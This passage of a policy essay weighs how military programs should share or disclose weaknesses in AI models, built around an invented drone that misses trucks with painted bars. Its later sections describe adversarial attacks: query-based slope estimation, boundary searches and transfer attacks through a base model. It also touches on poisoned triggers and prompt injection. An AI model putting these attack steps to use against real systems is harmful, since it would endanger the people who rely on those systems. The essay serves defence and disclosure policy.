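GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) offers more direct evidence on AI, from 13 purchases at four federal agencies. Four of the purchases were military: an Air Force chatbot, a targeting aid for an Army combat vehicle, the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared AI infrastructure and testing, and Maven, which searches imagery for potential targets that people then assess. Maven does much the same work as the drone's model. In April 2025 the White House budget office had told agencies to use a common online repository to share what they learned about buying AI. GAO found that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting these lessons, and that as of September 2025 none had a policy requiring it. Officials said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. The Defense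 Department accepted GAO's recommendation to change its policy.

These were mostly lessons about contracts, data rights and prices, and the sample does not represent all federal AI. But one civilian example involves a weakness in a model. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a vendor's model to find disaster damage in aerial images. Its officials noticed that the model had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors on images from regions unlike those in the training data. They told the vendor but kept no record of having done so. FEMA then continued with the vendor for another 12 months, and GAO pointed out that other FEMA staff using the same contract might never benefit from what their colleagues knew. (FEMA had retired the system by February 2026.)

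GAO attributes the lapse to missing requirements and does not mention classification. That complicates the case for sharing among cleared people, since they can't share findings that nobody wrote down. FEMA also could not give the model's outputs to federal and state partners, because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. Similarly, the drone office's contract might not let it give the model to another test team, even if that team has clearances and a need to know.

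### How one AI flaw can spread under several names

Many conventional weapons contain commercial and open-source software and inherit its weaknesses, as GAO noted in 2018. AI programs share more than code. Two programs may start from the same base model, and therefore the same weights. They may train on the same images, and if those images show hardly any vehicles with bold markings, both models may learn to ignore such vehicles. They may also hire the same firm to label the vehicles in their images. If the firm tells its staff to skip any vehicle half hidden by a tree, both models will tend to skip half-hidden vehicles. If the programs then use the same test images, both models will pass with the same flaw.

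A routine processing step can introduce a vulnerability. Image-recognition models usually work on small images, so software first shrinks each photograph. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, report that the default image-processing functions in most machine-learning libraries are open to manipulation. Safer functions exist, but a model trained on images prepared with the default function needs substantial retraining before it works well with another. A program that learns of the problem before training can avoid that work by changing one setting. If a report stays within one program for two years, the next program may train its model before learning of the problem and then have to retrain it.

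Deliberate sabotage strengthens the argument for sharing. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on Air Force AI, warns that open-source components may contain something an adversary contributed, or an unpublished weakness that an adversary has found, and that either can end up in a delivered military system. A model with poisoned training data has too many possible triggers for testers to try them all. They can test for threats that a red team has already found, and the National Academies conclude that red teams and testers must work very closely together. If one program happens to find a planted trigger, its report may therefore be the only practical way for another program to find the same one.

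The drone case shows how a shared flaw could go unrecognized. The test team describes it as "reduced detection of vehicles with high-contrast markings". Guards at the airfield notice that the cameras sometimes miss a contractor's striped delivery trucks, and they log a faulty lens. The allied army sees its drones overlook a vehicle on exercise and blames the crew. No file connects these three accounts. The drone's vendor eventually retrains its own copy of the model, but the base model's developer, who has heard nothing about the flaw, releases a new version that still has it, and a third program buys that version.

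Civilian software has a partial remedy in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier so that two companies can tell they are discussing the same one. A flaw that a military program keeps secret gets no public identifier. Musser and colleagues add that AI lacks a standard way to track models, datasets and their weaknesses. The Defense Department has a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities, from which GAO chose its four military examples. Officials could use such a list to match findings with programs, but only if it records the base model, training data and image software that each activity uses.

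A shared component does not prove a shared flaw, because tailoring a base model can remove the flaw. Musser and colleagues also warn that a measure that protects one version of a model may not protect another. If the airfield office gets the report, it may spend two weeks testing its cameras and find nothing wrong, but that answer is worth the time. Copying the drone's remedy and assuming without testing that it works would be more dangerous.

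### What the 2022 workshop said about sharing

The paper by Musser and colleagues came out of a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held in July 2022. Participants included security staff from industry, academic researchers, lawyers and government officials. One of the paper's co-authors headed test and evaluation in the Pentagon's AI office. The participants discussed AI in general, without focusing on weapons.

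Participants found that people who discovered a weakness in an AI system, or saw an attack on one, rarely told anyone outside their organization. Several from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges but had no network for them, and that bureaucracy, policy and culture made sharing difficult. Public databases of AI incidents mostly recorded accidents and misuse, and they depended on public reports. Musser and colleagues recommended that organizations using AI set up sharing arrangements, which could range from informal meetings to a formal body with its own repository. Participants disagreed about how open developers should be, and many stressed that openness should not mean publishing every weakness.

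This is close to the case for cleared sharing, although the participants had in mind a trusted forum, not a security clearance. Their account of the missing networks is more than four years old, and someone may have filled part of the gap since. Many cybersecurity teams also lack the machine learning knowledge to recognize an attack on a model, a problem that the workshop identified and that a new forum would not fix. In 2018 GAO reported that military programs struggled to hire people who understood both cybersecurity and weapons, and that test staff tended to leave for better-paid private jobs once they had experience. The number of cleared people who could make use of the exact paint pattern is therefore probably small.

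### A tear-line report for the drone

Full details need not go to everyone if few readers can use them. In a tear-line report, the author puts material that can go to people with lower clearance or none below a marked line. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea from a workshop of 22 experts on estimating the risks of advanced AI. Participants wanted to share general insights widely and reserve detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Some suggested that the amount of detail should depend on the recipient's clearance or legal duties. They were discussing risk estimates, but one of their reasons also applies well to weaknesses in weapons. The general structure of a problem is often more useful to others than the exact values, which are more sensitive and less likely to apply elsewhere.

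The drone's test team could write its finding at four levels of detail. The entries below are invented, like the rest of the case. In them, the team has also pointed a heat sensor at the trucks and found that the sensor still worked.

| Level of detail | What the text would contain | Who could receive it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of weakness | Some image-recognition models in service can miss vehicles with painted markings. | Any program that uses image recognition, including staff without a clearance, as CUI | Ask for a test, and stop treating an empty picture as proof of an empty road |
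| Conditions of failure | In daylight the drone missed about nine in ten marked trucks. A heat sensor still showed them. | Drone crews, artillery staff and trainers with a Secret clearance | Check with the heat sensor before relying on the drone |
| Affected components | The name and version of the base model, the training pictures and the image software | Cleared engineers and testers in other programs, and the drone's vendor | Compare the list with their own parts and find a match |
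| Working exploit | The exact pattern, with colors, bar widths and test video | The test team and the few engineers who will retrain the model | Reproduce the failure, train against it and confirm the repair |

Crews on patrol need to know the conditions of failure and that the heat sensor still works, but not which company trained the base model. Airfield engineers need the list of components to see whether the report concerns them. If they find the base model on their own parts list, they can ask the drone's test team to try the pattern on a copy of their camera model. The airfield office then learns whether its cameras fail, but never receives the pattern itself. However, this leaves one small team to do everybody's testing, and other programs may wait months for a turn.

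The conditions of failure are the hardest part to write, because a precise description such as "pale diagonal bars" comes close to being the exploit. "Painted markings" reveals less, but a crew member who sees a barred truck will then not know what it means. Some crews may need to see a photograph, and commanders would have to accept the risk of disclosure for those crews.

Someone with both the conditions and the list of components could buy the base model and search for a pattern that works, so a group should not automatically receive everything above its own row in the table. The class of weakness may be so general that it teaches an engineer nothing new, since researchers have published attacks of this kind for years. Its value is the official confirmation that a system in service has the problem, which would also be useful to an adversary.

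### More readers, more risk

Officials who prefer to keep the report inside the drone program object that every added reader is another person who could leak it, lose it or have it stolen. A simple calculation shows how quickly small risks can add up. Let *e* be the chance that any one reader exposes the document in a year, and *n* the number of readers. If the readers' risks are independent, the chance that the document gets out is

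*q = 1 − (1 − e)^n*.

Suppose that *e* is one in 2,000, an invented figure. The last column of the table applies the break-even formula for sharing to the resulting *q*. The calculation again assumes that the adversary has a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw unaided and that the program can remove 10 percent of the risk on its own.

| Readers of the exact pattern | Chance that it gets out in a year | Share of risk that sharing must remove |
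|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 17% |
| 200 | 10% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 87% |

To be justified, publishing the whole report would have to remove 91 percent of the risk. Sharing it with 2,000 readers is almost as hard to justify, so the objection is sound against a policy of sending everything to everyone with a clearance.

But almost none of those 2,000 people need the pattern. Twenty can have it, while the rest read only about the class of weakness or the conditions under which the drone fails. On these figures, somebody among the 2,000 will probably still let something slip. But an enemy who learns only that painted markings can defeat the drone still has to find markings that do. Dividing the report leaves the number of leaks about the same but makes the most likely ones less harmful. How much less depends on how hard it is to find markings that work.

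The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A thief who breaks into a network can take the report without needing a careless reader, so five copies on a contractor's ordinary servers may be less safe than twenty on a closed military network. An official deciding how widely to share the pattern should consider where each recipient will keep it as well as the number of recipients.

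## The case for telling researchers and the public

Supporters of publication often start from a rule about military ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for secure military communication. According to Hall, Mundahl and Park's *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), one was that a system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy gets hold of it. A cipher encrypts a message using a method and a key, a short secret that the sender and receiver share. An army has to give the method to every signals clerk, so the enemy will probably capture it eventually. The army can change the key quickly but not the method, so the protection should lie in the key.

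Kerckhoffs's rule does not require an army to publish its ciphers or every flaw in them. The army may keep *E* secret as an extra obstacle, provided it would be safe without that obstacle. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, and they don't ask anyone to disclose every detail. They object to relying on secrecy because it gives a false sense of safety and, they argue from decades of experience, indirectly weakens designs.

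The invented drone fails Kerckhoffs's test because it works only as long as the enemy doesn't know about the diagonal bars, and its crew has no key to change if the enemy shoots one down and studies the model. The army should have considered that before it bought the drone. But an official can't use the test to decide what to do with a report on drones that are already flying. In that case, supporters of publication argue that outside researchers find flaws and test repairs, that vendors act when publication is due, and that legislatures and voters can't judge a weapon whose failures they never see.

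### Outside researchers find flaws and test repairs

Programmers like to say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Hall and colleagues illustrate the idea with the history of anonymized data. Around 2000, organizations were releasing records with the names removed, believing that nobody could trace them to individuals. Critics doubted this, but the organizations took them seriously only after researchers had identified people in data from Netflix, AOL and population registers. Other researchers then developed differential privacy, a mathematical way to reason about how much a data release reveals about any one person. The open attacks exposed the problem and led to a better method, although nobody could take back the records already online.

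Military AI could benefit in a similar way, because few people with clearances understand attacks on models, while many researchers without clearances do. One published finding may also warn the makers of several models, because attacks can transfer from one model to another, as Dempsey described in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). If the university group published the bars as a flaw in the commercial base model, every company that uses that model could check its own product.

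But outsiders can help only if they can reproduce the failure. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this is harder for AI than for ordinary software, because it may require the model or its training data, and owners usually withhold both. Of the nine collections of AI incidents they compared, only three contained incidents that readers could reproduce. The university group could test a repair to the base model but could not tell whether it also worked in the drone's version, which the vendor had trained further on vehicle pictures the group has never seen.

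Cryptographers avoid part of this problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, runs competitions in which candidate ciphers must be fully published so that anyone can attack them. Companies then build the ciphers that survive into products whose overall design stays secret. An army could prefer base models that outsiders have already attacked in public and keep secret which one the drone uses, though this would help most before the purchase.

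Hall and colleagues draw their lessons from the history of computer security, but they also mention a rival comparison, between AI and biosecurity. Biological weaknesses can be very hard to repair, and so can weaknesses in a model. On that view, AI disclosure would be more a matter for governments than for an open community of researchers. The paper can't settle which comparison is better, because it relies on history and doesn't include an experiment.

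### Vendors act when publication is due

Researchers have already held AI companies to coordinated disclosure deadlines. A Google team found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, told OpenAI privately, and waited the customary 90 days before publishing.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how ready the industry is for such reports. They searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies drawn from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They checked company websites, the platforms that run reward programs and search engines, and found 168 documents. They sorted the contents under 15 headings, analyzed the passages on AI and compared archived versions to see when those passages first appeared.

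They found no reporting channel at all for 96 of the companies, or 36 percent. About 40 percent offered rewards for reports, but only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI weaknesses. Companies that supply models did better. About half of them mentioned AI, and only 8 percent had no channel. The policies also differed in which kinds of flaw they accepted:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
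|---|---|---|
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Planted instructions (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Talking a model out of its safety rules (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| Confident false statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

The diagonal bars are an adversarial example, a kind of flaw that came up only five times across all the policies, so the apparent acceptance rate of 80 percent means little. Some companies said they excluded flaws because nobody could repair them. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

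Policies also lagged behind research. Academics published the first extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor stated that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The gap was much shorter for flaws in language models, which the public was discussing widely by then.

The study covers what companies promise, but some do more and others may do less. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier team that told the makers of several commercial language models about an attack using invisible characters. The team got little response, and most of the makers had not fixed the problem at the time. Neither case shows how much difference a deadline makes.

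Little of this applies to the company that built the drone, because outsiders can't buy a drone to test and government testers can't threaten to publish. More of it applies to the base model's developer, which probably has a reporting channel. The university group could use that channel and set a publication date without knowing that any army was affected. The army would benefit from the fix only after its vendor had rebuilt the drone's model on the corrected version and tested it.

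A vendor may also deny that its model has a flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a procedure for such disputes. The vendor first publishes a model card, a document that describes the model's purpose, how accurate it should be and the known problems the vendor does not expect to fix within a year. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside that stated intent and scope. The person reporting a flaw submits sample inputs with the wrong outputs, and the vendor compares them with the card. If the vendor rejects the report, the person can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the vendor's confidential data but not share it. Once the vendor or the panel accepts a flaw, the vendor keeps the samples and runs them again on later versions, because retraining can bring back an old flaw.

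The procedure uses statistics because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. Suppose the drone's card included a promise that the model would mark 90 percent of trucks in daylight. If it had marked 42 of 50, the vendor could fairly answer that a model meeting the promise would do that badly about one time in eight. It marked only 4 of the 50 barred trucks, and the chance of a model that met the promise doing that badly is far below one in a trillion. The vendor could then argue only about whether the promise covered painted trucks.

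Most of this procedure could work in secret. An army could write the card into the contract, appoint cleared engineers to the panel and rerun the failed pictures on every new model, but a tester who lost the appeal could not go to the press. Cattell and colleagues were still planning a pilot when they wrote, so the proposal offers no evidence that vendors repair more flaws under it. One of their sample card entries warns that an image model is open to adversarial examples and should not be used for sensitive applications. With that entry, the base model's developer could turn away the university group's report, but the drone's vendor would have had a public warning before it started training the model on pictures of trucks.

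### Two military failures told in public

American officials have sometimes described failures of military AI openly. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), the program did well with data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time.

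The 90 percent was therefore the model's own estimate, not a success rate that the Air Force had measured. Nobody had attacked the model, and Simpson blamed the training data. In 2026 Military Times wrote that the model had scored about 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test with a second sensor.

Outsiders learned something useful from Simpson's figures. An operator who sees 100 detections marked 90 percent certain will expect about 10 to be wrong, but by those figures 75 would be. Any program office can check its own model for that gap between confidence and accuracy without knowing which model Simpson meant. An adversary learned that one experimental model had trouble with an unfamiliar angle, but Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, had already described this kind of brittleness in a report the year before.

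The other example comes from Squad X, a program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Phil Root, a DARPA official, told the story to Paul Scharre for a book published in 2023, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. Marines walked around in front of a detection system for six days to give it training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the system without being detected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

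The story depends on Root's account, as Scharre reported it. DARPA (2019) described a Squad X field test with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, when Root managed the program, but that may have been a different trial. Scharre cautioned that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023.

Root disclosed the whole exploit without explaining how the model worked. In the tear-line table for the drone, the cardboard box would go in the bottom row, with the details for the few engineers who retrain the model. The story is fairly safe because it doesn't connect the box to any system in service. If the Army had been guarding a base with the same model, intruders could have learned from the story to use a box. The case is a useful corrective for researchers because much of the academic literature studies specially printed patches. Cattell and colleagues cite it as a sign that attackers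 prefer easier methods.

In both cases, an official chose what to tell about an experiment. Program offices have less reason to voluntarily disclose a failure in a weapon they have already bought, so occasional stories can't replace regular reports.

### The Pentagon test office and its annual reports

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to assess whether weapons are ready for combat before mass production. By law, the office must send Congress an unclassified annual report that needs no distribution controls, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Another law requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. An edition restricted to people with official access would meet neither requirement.

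During the Biden administration, officials nonetheless moved to mark the public reports as controlled unclassified information. Grazier, a critic of the move, told Responsible Statecraft that it would have taken them out of public view. Another critic, Wheeler, said the public reports had already lost most of their content, and that under earlier directors readers could tell which weapons were succeeding and which were failing.

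On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to open the collection. An official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The worry that small findings reveal more when combined is familiar, and AI does make them easier to combine.

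That reason applies better to future reports than to old ones. Foreign intelligence services had years to copy the old reports, and POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the department's website for anyone who knew the addresses, so removing the links mainly inconvenienced ordinary readers. POGO has since posted links to the documents. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the public reports help "make sure critical deficiencies are fixed".

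The public reports contain less about AI than this dispute might suggest. The latest, DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, covers fiscal year 2025 and went to Congress in March 2026. In it, the office lists autonomy and AI with hypersonic weapons and directed energy as fast-moving technologies, and calls for test facilities, policies and staff that can keep up with them. The passage describes what testers need but gives voters no way to tell whether any particular model works.

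The office may also find less to report. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut its civilian staff. POGO reports that the office lost more than half its staff and cut the programs it oversees from 251 to 152. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Reopening the collection would not restore the lost oversight.

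Members of Congress can learn about the painted trucks in a classified briefing, but they can't then mention the trucks in an open debate on buying more drones, and the voters who pay for the drones learn nothing. The public reports are supposed to fill that gap, which they can do only if they identify the weapon and describe how badly it failed.

### Publishing while the weakness remains

Officials object that the enemy can read a public report as soon as it appears, while the drones in use still have the fault. On the figures used earlier, publishing the full report would have to remove 91 percent of the risk to break even, and a public warning is unlikely to do that when the repair takes two years. Many supporters of publication accept this and debate when to publish and how much.

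Researchers who find flaws in civilian software usually delay publishing the details, but the usual delay is too short here. If the army needs two years to replace the drone's model and the details come out after 90 days, crews fly for about 21 months with a weakness that anyone can look up. Publishing only after the last unit has the new model would protect the crews, but it would also let a slow program office control when the public learns of its delays. A fixed outer limit of, say, three years would put some pressure on the office but would expose any unit still waiting. The airfield cameras and the ally's drones would also need repairs before that date, and nobody has a list of everyone who uses the base model.

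Which details can be left out depends on the reader. Researchers need to know the pattern and the base model, but not which weapon is affected. Voters need to know that the drone missed nine in ten trucks under one condition and what the repair will cost, but not the pattern. Each group could have its own report, but an enemy who reads both may guess that they describe the same fault. The army might therefore have to choose which to release first. There is a better case for releasing the researchers' version, because it can lead to a repair and does not mention a weapon.

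The public version might take the form of a threat model, which Hall and colleagues describe. Security engineers publish these to set out which attacks a system is meant to resist and which it is not. A public threat model for the drone could state that its recognition has not passed tests against deliberately painted vehicles, and that commanders must use another sensor to confirm that a road is empty. Legislators could then ask why the army bought the drone. The enemy would learn that paint is a possible weakness, but not which patterns to use.

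The army could also publish its test methods and keep the results secret. DOT&E and several other Pentagon offices held a workshop on testing AI and autonomy in 2023, and DOT&E has listed a document from it on its *Publications* page. Simpson's and Root's stories would both make good test procedures. Testers would change the sensor and the angle, compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, and have a squad of Marines try to sneak past. A university group could run such tests on a commercial base model and publish the results without access to classified information.

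If test methods are published, vendors might train their models to pass those tests and little else. Hall and colleagues raise this problem for AI in general, since a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it, and they know of no close parallel in computer security. Testers could withhold some conditions and change them each year. Voters also learn nothing about the drone itself from published methods, so publishing them helps researchers much more than it helps the public.

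## Whether an adversary would find the weakness anyway

Classifying the drone report protects the drone only until the enemy learns about the bars. If the enemy would discover them unaided next month, secrecy protects the drone for a month, during which the airfield staff and the ally go without a warning. If the enemy would need ten years, the secret may outlast the drone. The break-even calculation used invented figures for the chance that the enemy would find the weakness unaided. Researchers have tried to measure this chance for ordinary software, where "rediscovery" means independently finding a weakness that someone else already knows about and keeps secret.

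### Rediscovery in ordinary software

Most of the numbers on this question come from two 2017 studies. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the RAND Corporation, covers 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a weakness) dating from 2002 to 2016. All of them attacked zero-days, which are weaknesses without a public fix. The data came from a company that, according to The Intercept (2017), sells exploits to governments and other customers. RAND treated the company as a stand-in for a national spy agency.

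Ablon, in slides also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, explained how the pair calculated the rate. They divided the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, they calculated the share of the company's weaknesses that outsiders had found and published. They then removed those weaknesses and carried the rest into the next interval, along with the company's new finds. The median share was 0.87 percent for 90-day intervals and 5.7 percent for one-year intervals. With all 14 years as a single interval, the share was 40 percent. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

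In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined bug records from four widely used products. Nearly all the weaknesses they included were of high or critical severity. They counted a weakness as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

| Software | Period | Weaknesses | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
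| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues describe the range from 10.8 to 21.9 percent as a yearly rate, excluding OpenSSL, which they call an outlier. "Yearly" is loose because people have little reason to report a flaw once the fix is public, so the count mostly stops then. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These are the corrected figures from October 2017. The first version, from that July, had higher rates for both browsers, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software had filed automatically.

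The two estimates differ mainly because the studies measured different things. RAND measured how often the public finds weaknesses in a private collection whose owner chose them for use in attacks. Herr and colleagues measured how often people who report bugs find the same ones. These people often search the same browser with similar tools, and some follow each other's published work, so their finds are not always independent. But poor record-keeping lowers the count of duplicate finds. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for about two years, and OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

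An official who keeps vulnerabilities secret also needs to know what share of them the adversary secretly holds, which neither study measured. Ablon wrote that the ideal would be to compare several private collections. Jason Healey of Columbia University raised the same objection when speaking to The Intercept, adding that people who hunt bugs for rewards look for different flaws than people who build attacks. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND's measure may also overstate the risk of discovery by a foreign spy agency, so the error could be in either direction.

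The result for the drone depends heavily on which study is used. Over the two years that a repair might take, the enemy has an 11 percent chance of finding the flaw at a rate of 5.7 percent a year, and a 39 percent chance at a rate of 21.9 percent. In the break-even calculation, sharing must remove about 51 percent of the risk at the lower rate and about 24 percent at the higher one. Ari Schwartz, who had taken part in the equities process at the Obama White House, thought even a one-in-ten chance was high enough to justify telling the vendor.

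Rediscovery rates also depend on how hard a flaw is to find. The bug-reward company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its clients' most severe flaws had duplicates 16.9 percent of the time, and those in the next tier 28.1 percent. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the chance of rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox as a measure of difficulty, and concluded that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find any. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to any one weakness. If a test team found the bars on its first afternoon, the enemy's chance of finding them is probably well above average.

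### Machines that search code

Skilled people did most of the searching for vulnerabilities in the period the 2017 studies cover. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models.

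Mosk counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026, and asked whether the count at the Glasswing firms grew faster after they got access. The main estimate comes from the equation

*log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access*,

where *N* is the number of flaws and *access* is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined and 0 otherwise. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences between firms, and the month effect absorbs whatever happened to everyone. Mosk found *β* = 0.784, which means growth by a factor of about 2.2, or roughly 36 more flaws per firm each month. Flaws that the firms credited to their own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. Against 26 large firms outside China the estimate was much smaller, about 40 percent, though that comparison ends in May and covers only the first two months of access.

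These flaws were in shipped products, and people had missed them. Any army that counted on an adversary overlooking a flaw in ordinary code should therefore shorten its estimate of how long the secret will last. This applies to the drone's video decoder, especially if it comes from an open-source library that anyone can give to such a model.

But Mosk did not measure rediscovery, and the evidence on attackers is mixed. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 percent. The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably, so the share fell because the firms were publishing many flaws that nobody was using. Mosk calls the fall suggestive. The data rule out a doubling of attacks, but the counts are too small to rule out a moderate change. The data also would not show whether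 a spy agency was secretly holding one of these flaws.

Weak evidence suggests that machines and people look for flaws in the same places. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it, and turned to other vendors' products. Mosk warns that some of this may continue an earlier decline. Reports from newcomers to the Glasswing firms' code rose at the same time, so those firms had certainly not found all the flaws.

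How soon adversaries catch up depends on their own models. Mosk cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading Chinese models perform about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. It may take longer, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the other American models. On a test of writing working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 21.4.

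All of this concerns code, whereas the diagonal bars exploit the weights of an image model. Mosk's study offers no evidence that a model that reads code well can also find such a paint pattern.

### China's two-day reporting rule

An adversary can also learn of weaknesses by requiring other people to report them. As Mosk describes, Chinese regulations have since 1 September 2021 required vendors to report any flaw they learn of in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish the details before a fix exists, and may not share them with organizations abroad other than the vendor.

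The rule gives a government office a list of flaws before most of them have a patch, when they are most useful to an attacker. If the ministry passes the list to intelligence or military agencies, those agencies could use the flaws against foreign users of the same products without spending time searching for them. Mosk doesn't examine whether the ministry does this, and the text of the rule isn't enough to tell. A government could want the same list to protect its own networks.

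The rule makes the 5.7 percent figure less reassuring for an American official, because RAND counted only the weaknesses that outsiders published. If a Chinese vendor has reported a flaw to its ministry but not yet fixed it, the adversary may know about the flaw without it appearing in any public record. If the flaw is in an open-source component that American weapons also use, the ban on sharing abroad makes American weapons programs less likely to learn of it.

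The rule could indirectly lead to the drone's flaw being reported. Suppose a Chinese maker of traffic cameras uses the same commercial base model, and its engineers notice that the cameras overlook trucks with diagonal bars. They have two days to report this if the law counts it as a vulnerability, but if the law covers only faults in code, they may log it as poor accuracy and tell nobody. The regulations as Mosk summarizes them concern "network products" and do not mention models.

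### Learning about a model from outside

An intruder into a conventional computer has to get past its defenses, but a model takes its input from the world, so an opponent can affect it without breaking in. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) cites an experiment in which researchers rotated a revolver in a picture and a vision system mistook it for a mousetrap. Marines beat a DARPA detection system with a cardboard box and a fir tree. Neither required any calculation, and anyone willing to try odd things in front of the camera could find some weaknesses in models.

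A more systematic opponent can use queries. Suppose the enemy can send pictures to a model and read the score it gives for "truck". The enemy describes a striped pattern by five numbers: the angle of the bars, their width, their spacing and two shades of paint. To find out how the angle matters, it tries the pattern with the bars 5 degrees steeper and then 5 degrees flatter. If *s* is the score, *θ* the angle and *h* the size of the step, the slope is approximately

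*[s(θ + h) − s(θ − h)] / 2h*.

The score falls from 0.93 to 0.86 when the bars are 10 degrees steeper, a change of −0.007 per degree, so steeper bars hide the truck better. The enemy does the same for the other four numbers, adjusts all five, and starts again. Each round takes ten queries, so 20 rounds take 200. Changing every pixel separately in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels would take 20,000 queries per round, so attackers usually search through simpler patterns or change many pixels at once.

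Some models return only an answer, without a score. To attack one, the attacker starts with a picture that already fools the model and blends it step by step into a picture of a plain truck until the answer changes. The attacker then searches along this border between right and wrong answers for a picture that still fools the model but looks more like the plain truck. This takes many more queries, because an answer alone gives the attacker less information than a score.

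Nobody outside the army can query the drone's model, so an enemy would probably have to use a transfer attack and search for patterns that fool the commercial base model. Those patterns may work on the drone's model too, because models trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features, though the vendor's further training may have made some of them useless.

The best-known early test of this method is in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues. They sent queries to models hosted by three companies, trained imitations on the answers, and altered pictures to fool the imitations. The model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84 percent of the altered pictures, Amazon's 96 percent and Google's 89 percent. These figures are old, and they come from small images of handwritten digits that the attackers fed directly into the models,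 without having to paint anything or photograph it from a moving aircraft. They show that an attacker can succeed without the weights, but not how often a pattern that fools an imitation would also fool a drone that looks for trucks.

An army can get a better estimate by running the attack itself. The test team could build 20 patterns on the base model, paint them on trucks, and count how many work on the drone. If none work, the flaw in the base model is of little help to the enemy, and the army could tell the base model's developer about it at less risk. If 15 work, the enemy can probably find its own pattern, and keeping the bars secret protects the drone less than the program office thinks.

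### Trials on a real road

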